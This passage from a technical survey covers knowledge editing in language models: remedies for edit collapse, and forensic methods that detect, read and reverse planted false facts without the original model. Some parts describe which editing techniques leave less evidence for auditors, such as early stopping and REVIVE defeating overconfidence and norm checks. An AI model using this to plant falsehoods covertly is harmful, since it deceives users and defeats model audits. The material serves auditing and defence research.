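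Early stopping also removes a clue that an examiner might use, which is the model's overconfidence in edited facts. The original Llama 3 gave facts it knew an average probability of 49%. After editing with MEMIT, the model gave the edited facts an average of 77%, but only 41% when the editing used early stopping. The DEED detector relies largely on this overconfidence, so it would probably work less well on edits made with early stopping.

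REVIVE filters each update before adding it to the matrix. It uses an SVD of the original matrix to find the dominant input and output directions, then deletes every part of the update that involves either. This leaves the largest pieces of the original matrix intact. The filter can be added to any editor that changes weights.

Norm-Anchor Scaling, from Liu, Zhu and colleagues, breaks the feedback loop by scaling every edit's target output vector to the same length. It sets that length by running trial edits on the original model. In Llama 3, the typical length is about 5.3, and varying the length from 4.6 to 6.0 changed the score after 4,000 edits by less than one point.

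These are some of the results on CounterFact:

| Remedy, base editor and model | Measure | Without remedy | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENCORE, MEMIT, Llama 3 | Overall score after 10,000 edits | 50.1 | 73.7 |
| REVIVE, MEMIT, Llama 3 | New answer more likely than old after 10,000 edits | 62.3% | 95.6% |
| REVIVE, MEMIT, GPT-J | New answer more likely than old after 10,000 edits | 54.0% | 97.6% |
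| Norm-Anchor Scaling, MEMIT, Llama 3 | Edits before collapse | 400 | 1,500 |
| Norm-Anchor Scaling, AlphaEdit, Llama 3 | Edits before collapse | 4,000 | None in 20,877 |

The models also kept more of their general abilities. Llama 3 edited with REVIVE retained an average of 86% of its original GLUE performance after 10,000 edits, whereas Llama 3 edited with AlphaEdit without REVIVE collapsed completely after 8,000. In 1,000 separate single edits to Llama 3, MEMIT succeeded 98.2% of the time with or without Norm-Anchor Scaling, so the scaling doesn't seem to work by weakening each edit.

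Methods that only trim the finished update helped less in the tests by Liu, Liu and colleagues. They added PRUNE and three similar methods to a version of AlphaEdit that ignored earlier edits, and each delayed collapse by a few hundred edits at most. Their batch-equivalent editor still had a success rate of 91.3% after 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 72.5% after 1,000 edits to 70.5% after 10,000. A version of the editor that repeatedly updated the inverse matrix accumulated rounding errors, and its success rate was only 81.2%.

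These successful remedies also leave less evidence. With REVIVE, the norm of GPT-J's layer 3 matrix rose by 55% instead of almost 200-fold. With the batch-equivalent editor, the norms of layers 4 to 8 in Qwen3-8B after 10,000 edits were 212, 189, 189, 192 and 214. Layer 4's norm had grown by a quarter since the 1,000th edit, but an examiner with only the final norms might not find anything unusual. ENCORE kept each layer's share of the output close to its share in the original Llama 3, so measuring the activations wouldn't help much either.

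Anyone with the original model would still find the edits easily. For REVIVE's norm to rise from 105.5 to 163.5, the total change must have a norm of at least 58. If the change is roughly at right angles to the original matrix, its norm is about 125, which is larger than the original matrix's norm.

### From a large norm to an editing history

Much larger weight norms in a few neighbouring layers than in the rest are good evidence that someone heavily modified those layers. If the increase is in the second MLP matrix of early or middle layers, repeated knowledge editing is a likely cause, though fine-tuning limited to those layers could also be the cause.

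The increase in a matrix's norm doesn't show how many facts were edited. After 10,000 MEMIT edits, the norm was more than ten times its original value in Llama 3 and almost 200 times in one layer of GPT-J. A single defective ROME edit could produce an increase between those two.

The norm also can't identify which facts were edited, because moving the Space Needle to Paris and moving it to Rome could produce updates of the same size. Sun and colleagues showed that an examiner who has the original model can still recover the subjects after several batches of edits. An examiner without it has to look for the edited facts in the directions of the edited matrix, where thousands of edits may overlap. Undoing a whole batch is a separate problem.

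A normal profile is weak evidence that a model is clean, because an attacker may need to plant only one falsehood.

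## Reading the new answer from the edited weights alone

An auditor who suspects one planted falsehood, and has no original model to compare with, will want to know which answer was planted. Youssef and colleagues built EditScope to recover that answer from the edited matrix. Their abstract describes it as working "solely based on the modified weights", with an accuracy of up to 99%. EditScope reaches that accuracy for some editing methods, but its training uses edits made to the original model, which this auditor doesn't have.

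### How EditScope works

A language model normally has fixed weights and receives a different text each time. EditScope keeps the text fixed and changes one weight matrix:

1. The examiner makes hundreds of practice edits and saves each edited matrix together with its new answer, such as "Paris".
2. The examiner puts one of these matrices into the model in place of the original matrix.
3. The model receives five tokens that the examiner has added to its vocabulary. They start with random vectors and have no meaning, and they are the same for every edit.
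4. The examiner compares the model's output with the practice edit's new answer and adjusts the weights of one chosen layer to make that answer more likely. The edited matrix itself stays fixed.
5. The examiner repeats this with the other practice edits until the results on a separate set of edits stop improving.

To read a suspect matrix, the examiner puts it into the trained model, feeds in the same five tokens and takes the output as the new answer. This step needs no prompt, subject or relation.

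ROME's formula suggests why a meaningless input can bring out the answer. If the edited matrix receives an input x, its output is

$$W'x=Wx+\frac{k^{\top}C^{-1}x}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}\,d.$$

The fraction measures how strongly x triggers the edit. It equals 1 for the subject's own key, but other inputs can reach 1 too. In the earlier example, the covariance matrix has diagonal (4, 1), one subject has the key (2, 1) and a rival has the key (1, 2). The input (0, 2) is neither key, but it triggers an edit to the first subject at strength 1 and an edit to the rival at strength 0.94. Training probably finds an input like this, which triggers almost any edit. The later layers then turn the residual vector d into "Paris", much as they would after a real prompt.

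This explanation fits what Youssef and colleagues found when they varied which layer they trained. Accuracy was high when they trained the edited layer or any single layer before it. When they trained a later layer, accuracy fell with its distance from the edited one. Training an earlier layer changes the input to the edited matrix, while training a later layer can only change how the matrix's output is processed.

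### Results for ROME

Youssef and colleagues trained EditScope on 600 CounterFact edits from 20 relations and used another 100 to decide when to stop training. They tested it on 300 more edits from the same relations and on 330 from 11 relations not in the training set. Each matrix contained one edit.

For ROME edits from the 20 training relations, EditScope gave the right new answer 99.40% of the time on GPT-2 XL, 96.47% on Llama 3 and 91.20% on Qwen2.5. In the earlier version of the paper, accuracy on relations not used in training was only about two percentage points lower for GPT-J and three for Llama 3. The Llama 3 results are notable because the row-similarity test failed on that model.

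Youssef and colleagues attribute the high accuracy to overfitting. The edit makes the new answer so likely that a model containing the edited matrix tends to produce it even when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

Testing on new relations doesn't guarantee that the answers are new, however. Youssef and colleagues list one example edit for each of their 31 relations. "Tamil" is the new answer both for the original language of a film and for an official language of Canada's Northwest Territories, and "Sweden" also appears under two relations. Some test answers could therefore have occurred in training, and the paper doesn't report a test restricted to answers absent from training.

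Still, memorised answers can't explain most of the accuracy. The layers before the edited matrix receive the same five tokens every time, so after training their output is identical for every edit, and they can't store a table that matches edits to answers. Only the edited matrix varies, so the difference between "Paris" and "Tamil" has to come from there. Training could still bias the output towards common answers, or towards cities and languages in general. An examiner could measure this by leaving every "Paris" edit out of the training set and checking whether EditScope still reads "Paris" from such an edit.

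EditScope was less accurate on a second dataset, which Youssef and colleagues built from the knowledge base YAGO to get more varied relations. The new answers in this dataset include "Toby Neugebauer", "High Voltage Software" and "Ōhura River", which are rarer than most CounterFact answers and take several tokens. A real attacker could easily insert a false answer more like these than like "Paris". EditScope's training objective, as Youssef and colleagues write it, treats the answer as a single token, so an examiner may recover only the beginning of such a name.

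### MEND, MEMIT and AlphaEdit

The other editors change several matrices at once, six for MEND and five for MEMIT and AlphaEdit in these tests. Youssef and colleagues trained only the layer just before the first edited one and ran each experiment three times. These are the average shares of new answers that EditScope got right:

| Editor and model | Relations seen in training | Unseen relations |
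|---|---|---|
| MEND, GPT-2 XL | 99.45% | 99.16% |
| MEND, GPT-J | 99.72% | 99.52% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 | 91.19% | 83.35% |
| MEMIT, Mistral 7B | 66.19% | 61.21% |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 1.89% | 0.31% |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 | 2.83% | 0.08% |

The MEND result is useful because KSTER's derivation doesn't apply to MEND. EditScope doesn't need to decode the edit's rows. But Youssef and colleagues used the same published MEND networks to make both the training and test edits, whereas an attacker might train different ones.

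On Qwen2.5, EditScope read MEMIT edits as well as it read ROME edits, even though MEMIT divides the change among several matrices. Dividing the change hides an edit less effectively from EditScope than from a test that checks one layer at a time, because the model contains all the edited matrices and their effects add up. Youssef and colleagues suggest that better training settings might improve the result on Mistral.

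Each of these edits changed a single fact, and Youssef and colleagues didn't test EditScope on batches. An input that triggers almost any edit would trigger all 100 facts in a batch, and the output would mix their answers. EditScope would at least have to return a ranked list of tokens instead of one answer.

EditScope failed on AlphaEdit. Youssef and colleagues attribute this to AlphaEdit avoiding overfitting, which leaves the new answer less strongly present in the edited model than it is with ROME or MEMIT. But a successful AlphaEdit edit still makes the model give the new answer to the right question, so the weakness must be on other inputs. AlphaEdit's projection may be the reason, because it removes the directions that ordinary keys use most, which different subjects' keys probably share.

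For example, suppose the projection keeps only the last of three coordinates, and two subjects have the keys (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, −1). Both keys have positive first and second coordinates, but the projection removes those, and the last coordinates have opposite signs. Any input that triggers one edit pushes the other in the wrong direction, so no single input can bring out both answers. If this happens in real models, training an earlier layer for longer wouldn't help much. Training a later layer might, since its input does vary with the edit, but Youssef and colleagues didn't try that on AlphaEdit.

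### Predicting the relation

Knowing the new answer isn't enough to identify the edited relation. "Paris" could be the Space Needle's location, an architect's birthplace or a company's headquarters. Youssef and colleagues therefore trained a separate classifier to predict the relation of a ROME edit from the edited matrix.

They first used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of examples varies most, to reduce each matrix of millions of numbers to 50. A simple linear classifier then learned from 50 edits per relation, and they tested it on 50 others. They repeated each experiment with five random selections of relations. These are the average accuracies on CounterFact:

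| Relations to choose from | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.40% | 90.32% | 84.64% | 72.94% | 64.88% |
| GPT-J | 96.00% | 92.24% | 83.20% | 68.10% | 57.20% |
| Llama 3 | 92.40% | 78.56% | 56.72% | 33.36% | 26.59% |
| Random baseline | 50.60% | 19.60% | 10.32% | 5.30% | 3.59% |

With 30 relations, the classifier was wrong about a third of the time on GPT-2 XL and almost three-quarters of the time on Llama 3. Youssef and colleagues suggest that auditors focus on the relations they suspect an attacker would target, which keeps the number of choices small. But the classifier always picks one of the relations it was trained on, so it will mislabel an edit to any other relation.

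Some of the errors may come from similar relations. Five of the 31 CounterFact relations have a language as the answer, including a person's mother tongue and the language a person uses. The YAGO relations differ more, with answers such as rivers, painters and airport codes. When choosing among 15 YAGO relations, the classifier was right 92% of the time on GPT-2 XL and 74% on Llama 3, compared with 76% and 44% for 15 CounterFact relations. This pattern would also appear if the classifier mainly recognised the kind of answer. In that case, the classifier would add little for an auditor who already has the answer from EditScope.

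### Where the original model comes in

The earlier version of the paper explicitly gives the examiner the original model, including the matrix that the editor later changed. The published version assumes that the examiner doesn't have that matrix. That assumption holds in the final step, where the trained model receives only the suspect matrix. But Youssef and colleagues made their practice edits by running the editor on the original model, and the test edits started from the same original matrix.

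The relation classifier depends on this shared starting point in a way that is easy to calculate. PCA begins by subtracting the average of the training matrices. If every practice matrix is the same W plus its own update ΔWᵢ, and the average update is $\overline{\Delta W}$, the subtraction gives

$$W'_i-\left(W+\overline{\Delta W}\right)=\Delta W_i-\overline{\Delta W}.$$

W cancels exactly, so the classifier works on weight differences, much as an examiner with both models would. If the suspect matrix came from a different original, the difference between the two originals would remain in the result and could be much larger than the edit.

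*The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026) classifies DEED, the detector that checks a list of suspect facts, as a method that needs the original model, because DEED's training examples come from that model. By the same standard, EditScope and the relation classifier also need the original model.

If an examiner who has only the edited model made the practice edits on top of the suspect edit, EditScope would learn to suppress the answer the examiner is looking for. Every practice matrix would contain the planted "Paris" as well as its own new answer. "Paris" would be wrong for nearly all of them, so training would favour an input that doesn't trigger the planted edit.

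A related model might be a better substitute. If the suspect model is a private fine-tune of a public one, the examiner could make the practice edits on the public version. DEED worked when trained on a base model and applied to an instruction-tuned version. EditScope might transfer similarly, because it mainly needs an input that triggers edits in both models, but Youssef and colleagues tested it only on edits to the model it was trained on.

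The examiner also needs to know, or guess, the editor and the layer. In each experiment, the training and test edits used the same editor. For a single fact, MEMIT and ROME updates have the same row direction, so EditScope might transfer between them, but this is untested too. If the layer is unknown, the examiner could train a version of EditScope for each candidate layer and try them all. However, EditScope outputs a token for any matrix, edited or not. The reported accuracies apply only to edited matrices, so an output of "Paris" isn't evidence that anyone edited the model.

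EditScope may be most useful to someone who also has the original model. KSTER can find the Space Needle from the weight difference, but it needs a pool of candidate prompts that includes the right relation. EditScope could supply "Paris" without that pool, and the examiner could then look for a question about the Space Needle that the edited model answers with "Paris". EditScope would also suit someone who screens many altered copies of one public model, because one round of training would cover all copies edited with the same method at the same layer.

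### The missing subject

Even when EditScope and the relation classifier are both right, the auditor has only (?, is located in, Paris), without the subject, the Space Needle. No published method seems to recover the subject from a single edited model without either the original model or a list of facts to check.

KSTER, the attack by Sun and colleagues, is the best method for finding subjects, but it takes the original model and the weight difference as inputs. The edited model can supply the candidates' keys just as well as the original can, but the weight difference is harder to replace.

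For a strong edit, the examiner might use the largest SVD piece of the edited matrix instead. In the first two-by-two example, the largest piece of W′ was exactly the edit, so multiplying it by C would recover the key's direction just as it does with ΔW. GPT-2 XL comes closest to this, because its largest piece nearly matches the update. But Youssef and colleagues measured that match on the output side of the matrix, and the subject is on the input side. Multiplying by C would also amplify any error in the directions common to ordinary keys. In Llama 3, the largest piece matches the update poorly, so the examiner would have to test several pieces, most of which have nothing to do with the edit.

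An EditScope-style model could also learn to output the subject instead of the new answer, but this is probably harder. When the edited matrix receives the Space Needle's key, it adds a vector that leads to "Paris", and the model has no built-in way to run that step backwards. Goel and colleagues had a similar problem with fine-tuned models. Their adapters could describe a hidden behaviour but couldn't name the code that triggered it.

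The more practical option is to search for the edited subject by querying the model. An auditor who knows the relation and the answer can put every name on a long list before "is located in the city of", note the names for which the model answers "Paris", and remove those that an encyclopedia also places in Paris. For ten million names, the prompts contain roughly 120 million tokens, which an eight-billion-parameter model can process in a few hours on one modern graphics card. But models also make ordinary mistakes. If the model wrongly placed even one name in 1,000 in Paris, the auditor would have 10,000 suspects.

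Toketive, a method from Baser and colleagues, could help sort them because it checks a named fact using only the edited model. It splits the same prompt into tokens in unusual ways. For example, someone running the model locally could enter "Needle" as "N", "eed" and "le". This keeps the letters the same but changes the model's internal states, so an edit made for the usual tokens may no longer take effect. Toketive selects splits that change the subject's internal state by a moderate amount and counts how often the model still gives its usual answer. If the model gives that answer too rarely, Toketive labels the fact as edited.

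Baser and colleagues tested this on five models with 8 to 13 billion parameters and six editing and unlearning methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. They checked each fact once in the edited model and once in the original, so half the cases were edited. Toketive's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 84.2%. The best competing method scored about 67%, roughly what a detector would score by labeling every fact as edited. A detector that scores 84.2% on this test detects at least 73% of the edited facts. If it detects all of them, it also flags about 38% of the unedited ones.

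At that rate, Toketive would cut 10,000 suspects to about 3,800. The true rate on the auditor's list could be higher, because Baser and colleagues used only facts that the original models answered correctly, whereas the model gives a wrong answer for every name on the list. Many of those wrong answers may be only weakly held, and unusual tokens could easily change them, which would make them look like edits.

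## Recovering the old answer from the edited weights alone

Suppose an auditor has worked out that someone edited a model to place the Space Needle in Paris, and now wants the model to answer "Seattle" again. If the auditor doesn't have the original model to query, the old answer has to come from the edited one. The edit left nearly all of that model's weights unchanged, so they may still encode the old answer. Researchers have recovered old answers by removing parts of the edited matrix and, in one case, by changing only the model's input.

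### Dropping the largest pieces

Youssef and colleagues drop the k largest SVD pieces σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ of the edited matrix and keep the rest:

$$W'_{(k)}=\sum_{i>k}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

They replace the edited matrix with this bottom-rank approximation and ask the model the question again. The method needs no training and no information about the edited fact, but it relies on ROME edits tending to appear among the components with the largest singular values.

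In the first two-by-two example, the edit was the largest piece, so dropping it gave back the original matrix exactly. Dropping the largest piece fails in the later example with a weak edit, because the largest piece of W′ there was the original matrix. For the subject's key (2, 1), the original output was (3, 6) and the edited output is (7, 4). Dropping the largest piece leaves (4, −2), which is the edit alone. A real matrix has thousands of pieces and can lose a few without much harm, but k, the number dropped, still has to be high enough to remove the edit and low enough to keep the pieces the model depends on.

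Youssef and colleagues tested 310 single ROME edits, ten from each of 31 CounterFact relations, with k from 0 to 15. They counted how often the next token matched the original model's and how often it still matched the edited model's. They also measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model's next-token probabilities, which is zero when the probabilities are identical.

| Model | Original token back, k = 1 | Original token back, best k | New answer remains, best k | KL divergence, k = 0 | KL divergence, k = 15 |
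|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87.1% | 94.5% (k = 11) | 1.3% | 6.04 | 0.01 |
| GPT-J | 32.3% | 80.0% (k = 14) | 2.3% | 11.57 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 | 5.5% | 80.0% (k = 15) | 6.5% | 10.07 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 | 31.9% | 62.9% (k = 13) | 26.1% | 8.99 | 1.53 |

Removing the new answer and restoring the old one are separate problems, and the main difficulty differs between the models in this table. In Qwen2.5, a quarter of the edits survived. When the new answer was removed, the original token returned about 85% of the time. In GPT-J, almost no edits survived, but about a fifth of the removed answers were replaced by something other than the original token.

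The percentages also somewhat overstate the method's success, because the next token isn't always the answer. The original GPT-J continued "Malha, in" with "the state of São", and the repaired model continued it with "the north of the country". This counts as a success because both begin with "the". In other cases the repaired model gives a plausible wrong answer, which an auditor without the original model would have no reason to doubt. For example, Llama 3 originally gave Canada as the singer Doug Paisley's citizenship, and an edit changed this to Belgium. With the 15 largest pieces removed, the model answered the United States.

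Dropping 15 pieces doesn't seem to hurt the model otherwise. On six language-understanding tests, repaired Llama 3 models did about as well as edited ones, and their scores varied less from edit to edit.

### Edits in several matrices

MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND change several matrices, so Youssef and colleagues dropped the k largest pieces from all of them at once. For MEMIT and AlphaEdit they also tried batches of 1,000 facts. These are the highest shares of original tokens they got back:

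| Editor and model | Single edits | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| MEND, GPT-2 XL | 74% (k = 1) | Not tested |
| MEND, GPT-J | 71% (k = 1) | Not tested |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | Not tested | 59% (k = 105) |
| MEMIT, Mistral 7B | 75% (k = 54) | 67% (k = 490) |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 | 55% (k = 33) | 47% (k = 1,065) |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 81% (k = 475) | 81% (k = 550) |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 | 64% (k = 2,162) | 63% (k = 1,065) |

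Recovering the old answer after an AlphaEdit edit requires a very large k because the edit doesn't stand out among the top pieces. Each of Llama 3's matrices has 4,096 pieces, so k = 2,162 removes more than half of them, in five layers. Surprisingly, the model still produces the original token 64% of the time. Many of those tokens probably depend little on the removed pieces, either because other layers supply the fact or because the token is easy to predict, such as "the".

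Larger batches made MEMIT edits harder to reverse but had little effect on AlphaEdit edits. Making the 1,000 edits in ten successive batches gave similar results. The number of edited facts is hard to infer from the best k, which for 1,000 facts was 105 in GPT-J and 1,065 in Qwen2.5.

### Choosing k without the old answers

These best values all come from comparing the repaired model with the original on the same edits used to calculate the percentages, and an examiner who could make that comparison wouldn't need the method.

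For ROME, the exact choice of k hardly matters. With k fixed at 15, every model in the first table was within 1.3 percentage points of its best result. But the examiner may not know that the edit was made with ROME, and the same k can work poorly for other methods. With k = 15 on Mistral, 49% of MEMIT edits still gave the new answer. With MEND, the risk is dropping too many pieces. In GPT-J, dropping one piece restored 71% of the original tokens, but dropping two restored only 11%.

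The MEND result also shows that an examiner with only the edited model can't rely on the new answer's disappearance to tell when the old one has been recovered. Fewer than 1% of the MEND edits in GPT-J still gave the new answer at either k = 1 or k = 2, so both removals would look successful, but k = 2 ruined most of the old answers. Stopping at the smallest k that removes the new answer would have worked here, though on Llama 3 the share of original tokens kept rising long after most ROME edits had gone.

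Two other approaches seem worth trying, though nobody appears to have tested them. The examiner could ask the question at many values of k and put more trust in an answer that stays the same over a wide range. Or the examiner could record the suspect model's answers to other questions, make practice edits that change those answers, and pick the k that restores the most of them. For the practice edits, the examiner would have to guess the editing method and the layer. The planted edit may also take up one of the top pieces, so k might have to be slightly higher than on a clean model.

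A high k can harm a model's general abilities. Zhang and colleagues found that disturbing the largest singular directions does the most damage, and Youssef and colleagues checked those abilities only at k = 15 in a single matrix.

### Undoing some edits and keeping others

Dropping whole pieces undoes every edit in the matrix, including corrections that a developer made for good reason. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* introduced a method for undoing chosen edits only. The examiner must already know which subjects and relations to reverse, but needs neither the old answers nor the original model:

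1. The examiner takes the largest SVD pieces of the edited matrix, 256 for GPT-2 XL and 512 for larger models, and leaves the smaller ones alone.
2. Every entry of every row and column in these pieces gets a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies it.
3. A copy of the model with all the large pieces removed serves as a rough stand-in for the original.
4. Training adjusts the gates until the model's next-token probabilities for the chosen facts resemble the stand-in's. A penalty discourages changes at any token other than the subject's last.

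For example, suppose one piece has the column (4, 2) and the row (1, 2), and two edited subjects have the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1). The piece adds (4, 2) to the first subject's output and (8, 4) to the second's. Dropping the piece would undo both edits. A gate of 0 on the row's second entry instead changes the row to (1, 0), so the piece still adds (4, 2) to the first subject's output but adds nothing to the second's.

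The method then stretches each gated vector back to its original length, so that the gates don't weaken every other fact that uses the piece. With only two entries this would overcorrect, but a real vector has thousands. The penalty matters more than the stretching. Without the penalty, GPT-2 XL kept only 23% of the ROME edits that should have stayed, compared with 74% for the full method.

They compared the gates with the simpler remedy of editing the chosen facts again. This baseline uses AlphaEdit to push the model towards the same stand-in's predictions. The table shows results for Llama 3 with 100 edits, of which the researchers reversed 50. "Restored" means the next token for a reversed fact matched the original model's, and "kept" means the next token for another edited fact matched the edited model's.

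| Editor and dataset | Restored before any reversal | Restored: gates | Restored: re-editing | Kept: gates | Kept: re-editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, CounterFact | 28% | 76% | 76% | 84% | 91% |
| MEMIT, CounterFact | 21% | 59% | 59% | 55% | 77% |
| AlphaEdit, CounterFact | 26% | 50% | 51% | 57% | 79% |
| ROME, zsRE | 3% | 73% | 61% | 87% | 86% |
| MEMIT, zsRE | 3% | 47% | 38% | 49% | 47% |
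| AlphaEdit, zsRE | 5% | 41% | 40% | 49% | 46% |

Both remedies are much more selective than dropping all 512 pieces, which restored the old answer for 79% of the ROME edits on CounterFact but kept only 31% of the other edits. Re-editing does at least as well as the gates on CounterFact, while the gates do slightly better on zsRE. The gates' advantage on zsRE is larger in GPT-2 XL, where they kept 77% of the other ROME edits and re-editing kept 47%. The researchers suggest that re-editing does more damage on zsRE because subjects recur in that dataset.

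Reversing one fact at a time is usually easier. In GPT-J with ROME edits on CounterFact, the gates restored 81% of the facts and kept 93% of the rest, while re-editing restored 77% and kept 99%. Neither helped much with MEMIT edits. The original token was already there for 35% of the facts, and the gates raised this only to 40%, the same as the stand-in. Both methods copy the stand-in, so neither is likely to do much better than it.

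These figures come from paraphrased prompts, which the researchers also used for training. On the editor's exact prompts, the gates restored only 46% of the ROME edits to Llama 3 on CounterFact and 56% on zsRE, compared with 0% and 3% for the edited model. About half the edits therefore still had some effect. An auditor who tests a repair only with the prompts used to make it could easily and wrongly conclude that a planted falsehood is gone.

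The researchers take their results as evidence that different edits occupy different entries of the large pieces, at least when there aren't too many edits. That may be right, but one Llama 3 matrix has 512 × (4,096 + 14,336), or about 9.4 million, gates, and training fits them to at most 50 facts. Many gate settings could therefore produce the right outputs without isolating any edit.

The method is less reliable after 1,000 edits. The researchers again tried to reverse 50 CounterFact edits. In GPT-2 XL with AlphaEdit edits, the gates restored 80% of the original answers and kept 76% of the other 950 edits. In Llama 3, they restored 55% and kept 44%, slightly worse than re-editing on both measures.

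With 1,000 MEMIT edits, Llama 3 seems to have collapsed. None of its answers to the 50 questions matched the original model's, and the KL divergence was 17. Re-editing had practically no effect, and the gates restored 30% of the facts while keeping 28% of the rest. The crude stand-in, which removed the 512 largest pieces from each edited matrix, did best by far. It recovered 63% of the original tokens and reduced the divergence to 0.73. Someone with a collapsed model and no backup might therefore do better to remove the large pieces than to reverse edits selectively.

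### One mask for many edits

Holmov and colleagues asked whether a single change to the edited matrix could undo edits to many facts. They trained a mask, a grid of zeros and ones with one entry for each weight in the matrix. Multiplying each weight by its entry sets some weights to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

They trained it on 3,000 ROME edits from ten CounterFact relations. For each training example they put that fact's edited matrix into the model and applied the same mask. Leaving aside some details of scaling, training minimises

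$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}+\max(0,\ f-0.10)+\max\!\left(0,\ 3-\log\frac{P(o)}{P(o')}\right),$$

where f is the share of weights removed and P(o) and P(o′) are the probabilities of the old and new answers. The last term reaches zero once the old answer is about 20 times as probable as the new one. The first term keeps the masked model's predictions close to the original's. Training therefore requires both the original model and the old answers to the training facts, although applying the finished mask requires neither.

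They then tested the mask on edits it hadn't seen, 1,700 separate ROME edits from the same relations and a different MEMIT batch of 1,000:

| Editor and model | Weights removed | Old answer more likely than new | Top prediction matches original |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
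| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

For MEMIT, the mask covers only the last of the edited layers, so the other layers still contain their share of the edits.

The last column is the better guide for an examiner, because "Seattle" can be more likely than "Paris" while the model answers "Portland". Some of the success could also come from a mask that favours common answers, because the training and test facts share the same ten relations and each set has only about 200 different old answers. The mask does carry over to relations that weren't in the training set, but less well in Llama 3.2 than in GPT-2 XL. On ten such relations, the old answer was more likely than the new one for 77% of ROME edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama 3.2.

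The mask also undoes about 70% of the average rise in perplexity that ROME causes in GPT-2 XL. One edit had raised perplexity to almost 22 million, and the mask brought it down to 55. In Llama 3.2, where editing had done little harm, the mask raised perplexity slightly.

ROME had made large changes to only 18% of the weights that the mask removes. Many of the removed weights feed a few output dimensions. In GPT-2 XL, the mask removes almost 75% of the weights for one dimension but less than 10% for most dimensions. Different ROME edits seem to depend on the same few dimensions, whatever their new answers are.

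An examiner without the original model can't train the mask as Holmov and colleagues did. The examiner might instead be able to train it on practice edits made on top of the suspect matrix, treating the suspect model as the original. This would spoil EditScope's training, but it looks more promising for a mask, because no training example would include a question about the Space Needle, and a mask that undoes edits it wasn't trained on might also undo the planted one. Nobody seems to have tried this.

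### Suppressed or erased

Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress old knowledge rather than erase it. The mask's success on facts outside its training data is good evidence for part of this conclusion. The mask can't contain the old answers for those facts, so the answers must come from the weights that remain.

ROME's formula makes this result less surprising. The edit replaces the output for the subject's key and affects other inputs only to the extent that they trigger the edit. The old output for that exact key can't be recovered from W′ alone. In the weak-edit example, the edited output (7, 4) could have replaced (3, 6) or anything else. But other layers may also hold the fact, and the edited layer may still produce something close to the old output when the subject's vector is slightly different. The fact as a whole can therefore fairly be described as suppressed,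 even though the edit overwrote one layer's output for the subject's key.

Holmov and colleagues argue that edits work by hijacking attention. They measured how much each part of the model adds to the answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, the MLP at the edited layer added 0.13 to the old answer's score before a ROME edit and 4.55 to the new answer's score after it. Attention in the following layers also added far more than usual, while the later MLPs added similar amounts for old and new answers. Llama 3.2 had a similar surge in attention's contribution in layers 19 to 21. The mask removed the surge in both models. Applying the mask during editing reduced ROME's success rate from 98% to 38%.

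The surge may be a consequence of the edit rather than its mechanism. Attention has to carry the result of a ROME edit from the subject to the end of the prompt, so a strong signal for "Paris" at the subject would increase attention's contribution in any case. Removing that signal would then remove the surge too. A better test would reduce only the later attention and leave the edited matrix unchanged. The drop to 38% shows that ROME can't easily compensate for the masked weights, but without a random mask of the same size for comparison, it's hard to tell how much of the drop is due to these particular weights. Holmov and colleagues also didn't test AlphaEdit or MEND.

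The most direct evidence for suppression comes from experiments that leave the edited weights unchanged. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser and colleagues trained 16 input vectors to place in front of every question. Unlike the text prefix they also built, these vectors don't have to correspond to real tokens. Across three models and five editors, including AlphaEdit, the vectors restored the original model's top prediction for 80% of edited facts that weren't in the training set. Even a single vector did so for 54 to 58% of MEMIT edits. The edit is still in the matrix, so the old answer must reach the output another way. The vectors probably shift the subject's key enough that it no longer triggers the edit, much as unusual tokenization does.

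Like the mask, the prefix was trained using the original model and 1,000 old answers. Baser and colleagues also found that prefixes raised factual recall in unedited models by 53.9% relative to ordinary prompting, so a prefix may improve factual recall in general, as well as bypass an edit.

None of these experiments shows that every edited fact survives. Each method failed to recover a substantial minority of the facts, which may have been erased or may still be there in a form the method missed. CounterFact's facts are also relatively easy to recover. Training data may mention the location of a famous building thousands of times, and a model can often infer a person's mother tongue from their name. Alice's phone number can't be inferred this way, and the model may have seen it only a few times and stored it in fewer places, so an edit could erase it more thoroughly than it erases "Seattle".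 Until someone tests this, we don't know whether an attacker could recover the number from the edited weights, so a developer has no good reason to treat an edit as deletion.
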